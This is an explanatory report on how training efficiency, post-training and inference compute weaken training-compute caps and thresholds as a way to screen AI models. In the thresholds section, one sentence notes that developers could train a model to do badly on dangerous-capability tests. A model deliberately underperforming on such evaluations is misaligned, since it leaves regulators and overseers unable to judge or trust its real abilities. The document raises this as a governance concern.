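Researchers often express a better training method as a multiple of compute. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute that an older one needs to reach the same performance, its efficiency gain is ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

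effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose one developer trains a model with the older method and 10²⁶ FLOP, and a rival trains one with the new method and 10²⁵ FLOP. Both models have an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, so they should perform equally well. If the rival used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have the better model with a fifth of the compute.

A cap on FLOP therefore limits capability only at a given date and level of know-how. If a treaty held every training run to 10²⁶ FLOP and training efficiency tripled each year, then after five years the largest permitted run could achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP could at the start. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the figure would be 10³¹ FLOP.

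### How well compute predicts performance

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing. Above that level, Epoch AI finds that accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. General capability correlates strongly with training compute, but Epoch AI notes that it also correlates with release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the correlation with compute doesn't show how much each contributed.

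Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of release period and developer. They used all three to predict how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to 69%.

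Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

The 80 to 90% figure depends on uncertain inputs. For GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the sample, Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 17 times the 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP implied by the midpoint assumptions about its hardware. In their regression, growth in compute more than explains the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best early model, to GPT-4.5. With the lower figure and the rest of the regression unchanged, it would explain a little over three-quarters. When they repeated the analysis without the estimates from that source, compute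 was still the main driver of improvement among the best models. But they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have set most of the recent records.

In September 2026, the largest known training run produced the top model. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It led in mathematics but not in software engineering, so which model was most capable depended on the task. Stewart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, so an eight-point lead equals about seven months of progress. Outsiders don't know how much compute Fable 5.2 took, or whether it took more than Astra.

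### How GPT-5 overtook a larger model

The clearest exception is GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 although it probably took less compute to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. Among models trained with the same methods, it finds that

capability score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is about 0.168 and b is higher for better methods. With GPT-4.5's methods, a gain of 0.56 would have required e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times as much compute. The value of k comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 among them, so the multiple could be anywhere from 16 to about 100.

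GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* finds that it did at least as well as the trend in earlier models predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. That trend comes from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. OpenAI's problem was that it had meanwhile found a much cheaper way to improve its models.

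Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other later stages. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training.

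OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But larger models take more time and compute to run through the practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

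The saving was partly a one-off. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites, it matches pretraining in eight months. After that, a developer can't keep up that growth without greatly increasing total training compute. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra took an estimated four times as much.

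### Grok 4's missing lead

xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any other known model at the time. Its capability score is 2.51, the same as that of OpenAI's earlier model o3. According to Epoch AI, o3 took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which puts it below about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or an eighth of Grok 4's total. GPT-5 scored 0.14 higher than Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute. By the formula above, 0.14 is worth a factor of 2.3 in compute, so OpenAI's methods were apparently more than ten times as efficient as xAI's.

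The publication Transformer reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked training improvements that other developers had made. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told it that xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result". This is an outsider's guess, and xAI hasn't published enough about its methods for anyone to check it.

Grok 4 compares more favorably with Claude Opus 4. It scored 0.25 higher, which is equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase in compute, and it used about 3.3 times as much compute as Opus 4, if the speculative estimate for Opus 4 is right. On these figures, xAI was roughly as efficient as Anthropic, and OpenAI was unusually far ahead of both. A threefold error in any of the compute estimates would change these comparisons considerably.

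### How fast training becomes more efficient

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from less than twofold to 60-fold, partly because researchers measure different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed and so counts only gains from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also focuses on algorithms, comparing old and new ones in controlled experiments.

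At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that matches a capability some model has already reached. This measure includes everything that helps a follower catch up, including better data. The table also includes a figure from Mertens and colleagues, who found a 7.5-fold gain shared by all developers over about 20 months, or roughly 3.4-fold a year.

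| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | Algorithms, for runs of about 10²³ FLOP |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4-fold | Improvements shared by all developers |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | The most capable models of their time |
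| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | One researcher's best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Matching a capability that already exists |

Over two years, the lowest rate multiplies a run's effective compute by 2.6 and the highest by 3,600. An analyst who wants a safe ceiling on capability would have to use a rate near the highest, which makes the ceiling very high.

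The highest figures probably overstate progress at the leading developers. In a comment on the post's LessWrong version, a reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with much less compute. Such catching up is still relevant to an analyst who wants to know how soon a small developer could match a large one.

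All the estimates based on released models rely on few data points, because developers often don't disclose training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Developers can also distort the estimates by training specifically for the benchmarks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips. In this model, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

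Forecasters often combine gains in efficiency with growth in hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the product of 1.5-fold growth in compute per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending, and the gain in efficiency. This implies that efficiency improves about 2.7-fold a year, near the low end of the table.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. Stewart reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology. But these are prices for running models, not training them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by giving it fewer parameters and training it on much more text, which may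 take more training compute. Using the fall in prices to adjust a limit on training compute could therefore move the limit in the wrong direction.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

A single efficiency multiplier may not fit runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues, all the improvements together would multiply efficiency by more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Most of this gain comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla study's better balance between parameters and data.

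Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which sparse models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An actor that could do only small training runs would gain little from sparse models, even if it knew exactly how they worked. A limit on compute would therefore hold it back more than the headline rates of progress suggest.

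However, the experiments went up to only 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ FLOP extrapolates the trend across five powers of ten. Better data may also explain much of the progress. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, training would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Over that period, developers moved from training on lightly filtered web pages to training on carefully selected and often synthetic text. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right but that neither accounts for all the evidence.

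### Experiments outside the largest run

A developer can make its best model more capable with compute that it doesn't use in its largest run. Birch, the hypothetical developer that concentrated its compute, did a run 32 times the size of Alder's largest. But Alder used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for experiments. If those experiments made its training methods 32 times as efficient as Birch's, the two developers' best models would be equally capable. That would be a lead of about three years if efficiency triples every year, or 18 months if it grows tenfold a year.

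Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so developers evidently think they are worth the compute. Developers can also use compute to make better training data. In mathematics and programming, for example, a model can produce many solutions, and software can check them and keep only the correct ones.

Useful experiments can be small. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

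He then counted how many innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. About half would have been possible if no project could use more compute than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. A single H100 could perform that much computation, around 10²¹ FLOP, in about a month. A limit of eight H100s per project would also have allowed about half.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to carry out the same calculation, and their inventors could test them without training a whole model. Researchers tested many of the others on small models. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, which together were about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s. One exception is ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips. It took hardly any FLOP but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so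 the hardware cap would have ruled it out.

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of research dramatically. His method may exaggerate their effect, because researchers with little compute would probably use it more carefully. But he counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, and everything that companies kept secret. The study also doesn't cover post-training, which has since become much more important.

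Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, half of such innovations will take more than 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and caps near that level could start to limit this research. A small laboratory could have invented the Transformer under either cap, but it could not have gained most of the Transformer's advantage, which appears only in runs far larger than the caps would allow.

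### Longer reasoning after training

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more inference compute. The model can reason for longer, or it can make many attempts and software can pick the best one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. It reached a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves without looking ahead. The same network reached 5,185, far above any human player, when it searched through thousands of possible continuations.

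For language models, Ord cites research suggesting that ten times the inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. He turns this into a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

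10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The range from 3 to 10 puts the result anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸.

This can undermine a capability estimate based on total compute, even though the total includes inference. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters. A normal answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 10,000 times as much reasoning takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸. An actor with a total of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could train the model and produce about 550,000 of these longer answers. By Ord's rule, they would be as good as the answers of a model whose training took 300 times the actor's total compute.

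Ord doesn't expect the rule to hold everywhere. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute doesn't help, so a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Raising the plateau takes substantial research, although OpenAI has shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, a small reasoning model. Extra inference also helps some tasks much more than others, and works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where people would need a long time to think.

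Extra inference compute is needed again for every task, so if each task takes 100 times as much, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. An actor with few chips might therefore match a leading model on a handful of important problems, but it couldn't offer that quality to millions of users.

### Thresholds and direct tests

These findings matter for laws that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and capability changes too quickly for a fixed threshold, and that researchers have predicted poorly which abilities appear at which scale. Better data, better training methods and extra inference compute can all make a smaller model more capable, but a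 training compute threshold doesn't measure them.

As evidence, Hooker lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Such comparisons are weaker than they look, because parameter count can understate the relative compute of a small model trained on far more text. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, from a year after Hooker wrote, supports her point better because it is about compute rather than parameters.

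*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sets out the usual reply, which is that compute should serve as a first filter. A model above the threshold isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer would have to test it. Developers can calculate training compute before they start, and regulators can check it afterwards. Capability tests come later, cost more and have no standard method. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one, and developers could deliberately train a model to do badly on these tests.

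A compute threshold can still miss dangerous models. The article mentions MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised tools like this can take far less compute than a leading language model, so they fall below a general threshold.

Regulators could lower the threshold to leave a margin for improvements after pretraining. The article cites estimates that these can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the compute would. To catch every model that might perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have to be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would also cover many ordinary models. Regulators could instead set the threshold in effective compute, such as the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP with 2023 methods, but there is no agreed way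 to calculate it.

Hooker's proposals would keep compute as one measure among several. She suggests a risk index that combines different indicators, and a threshold that moves each year to cover the same top percentage of new models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that by September 2026, writers on the subject were converging on the view that training compute is useful for preliminary screening but can't be the only test.

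Some older arguments are out of date. Hooker objected in 2024 that no deployed model reached the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the largest runs have now likely passed it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled near GPT-4's scale, but GPT-6 Astra has since used nearly 50 times GPT-4's training compute, so larger runs are evidently still worthwhile.

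The case against relying on a threshold alone has also become stronger. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers Grok 4, but it would miss a model like o3, which had the same capability score and probably took less than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.
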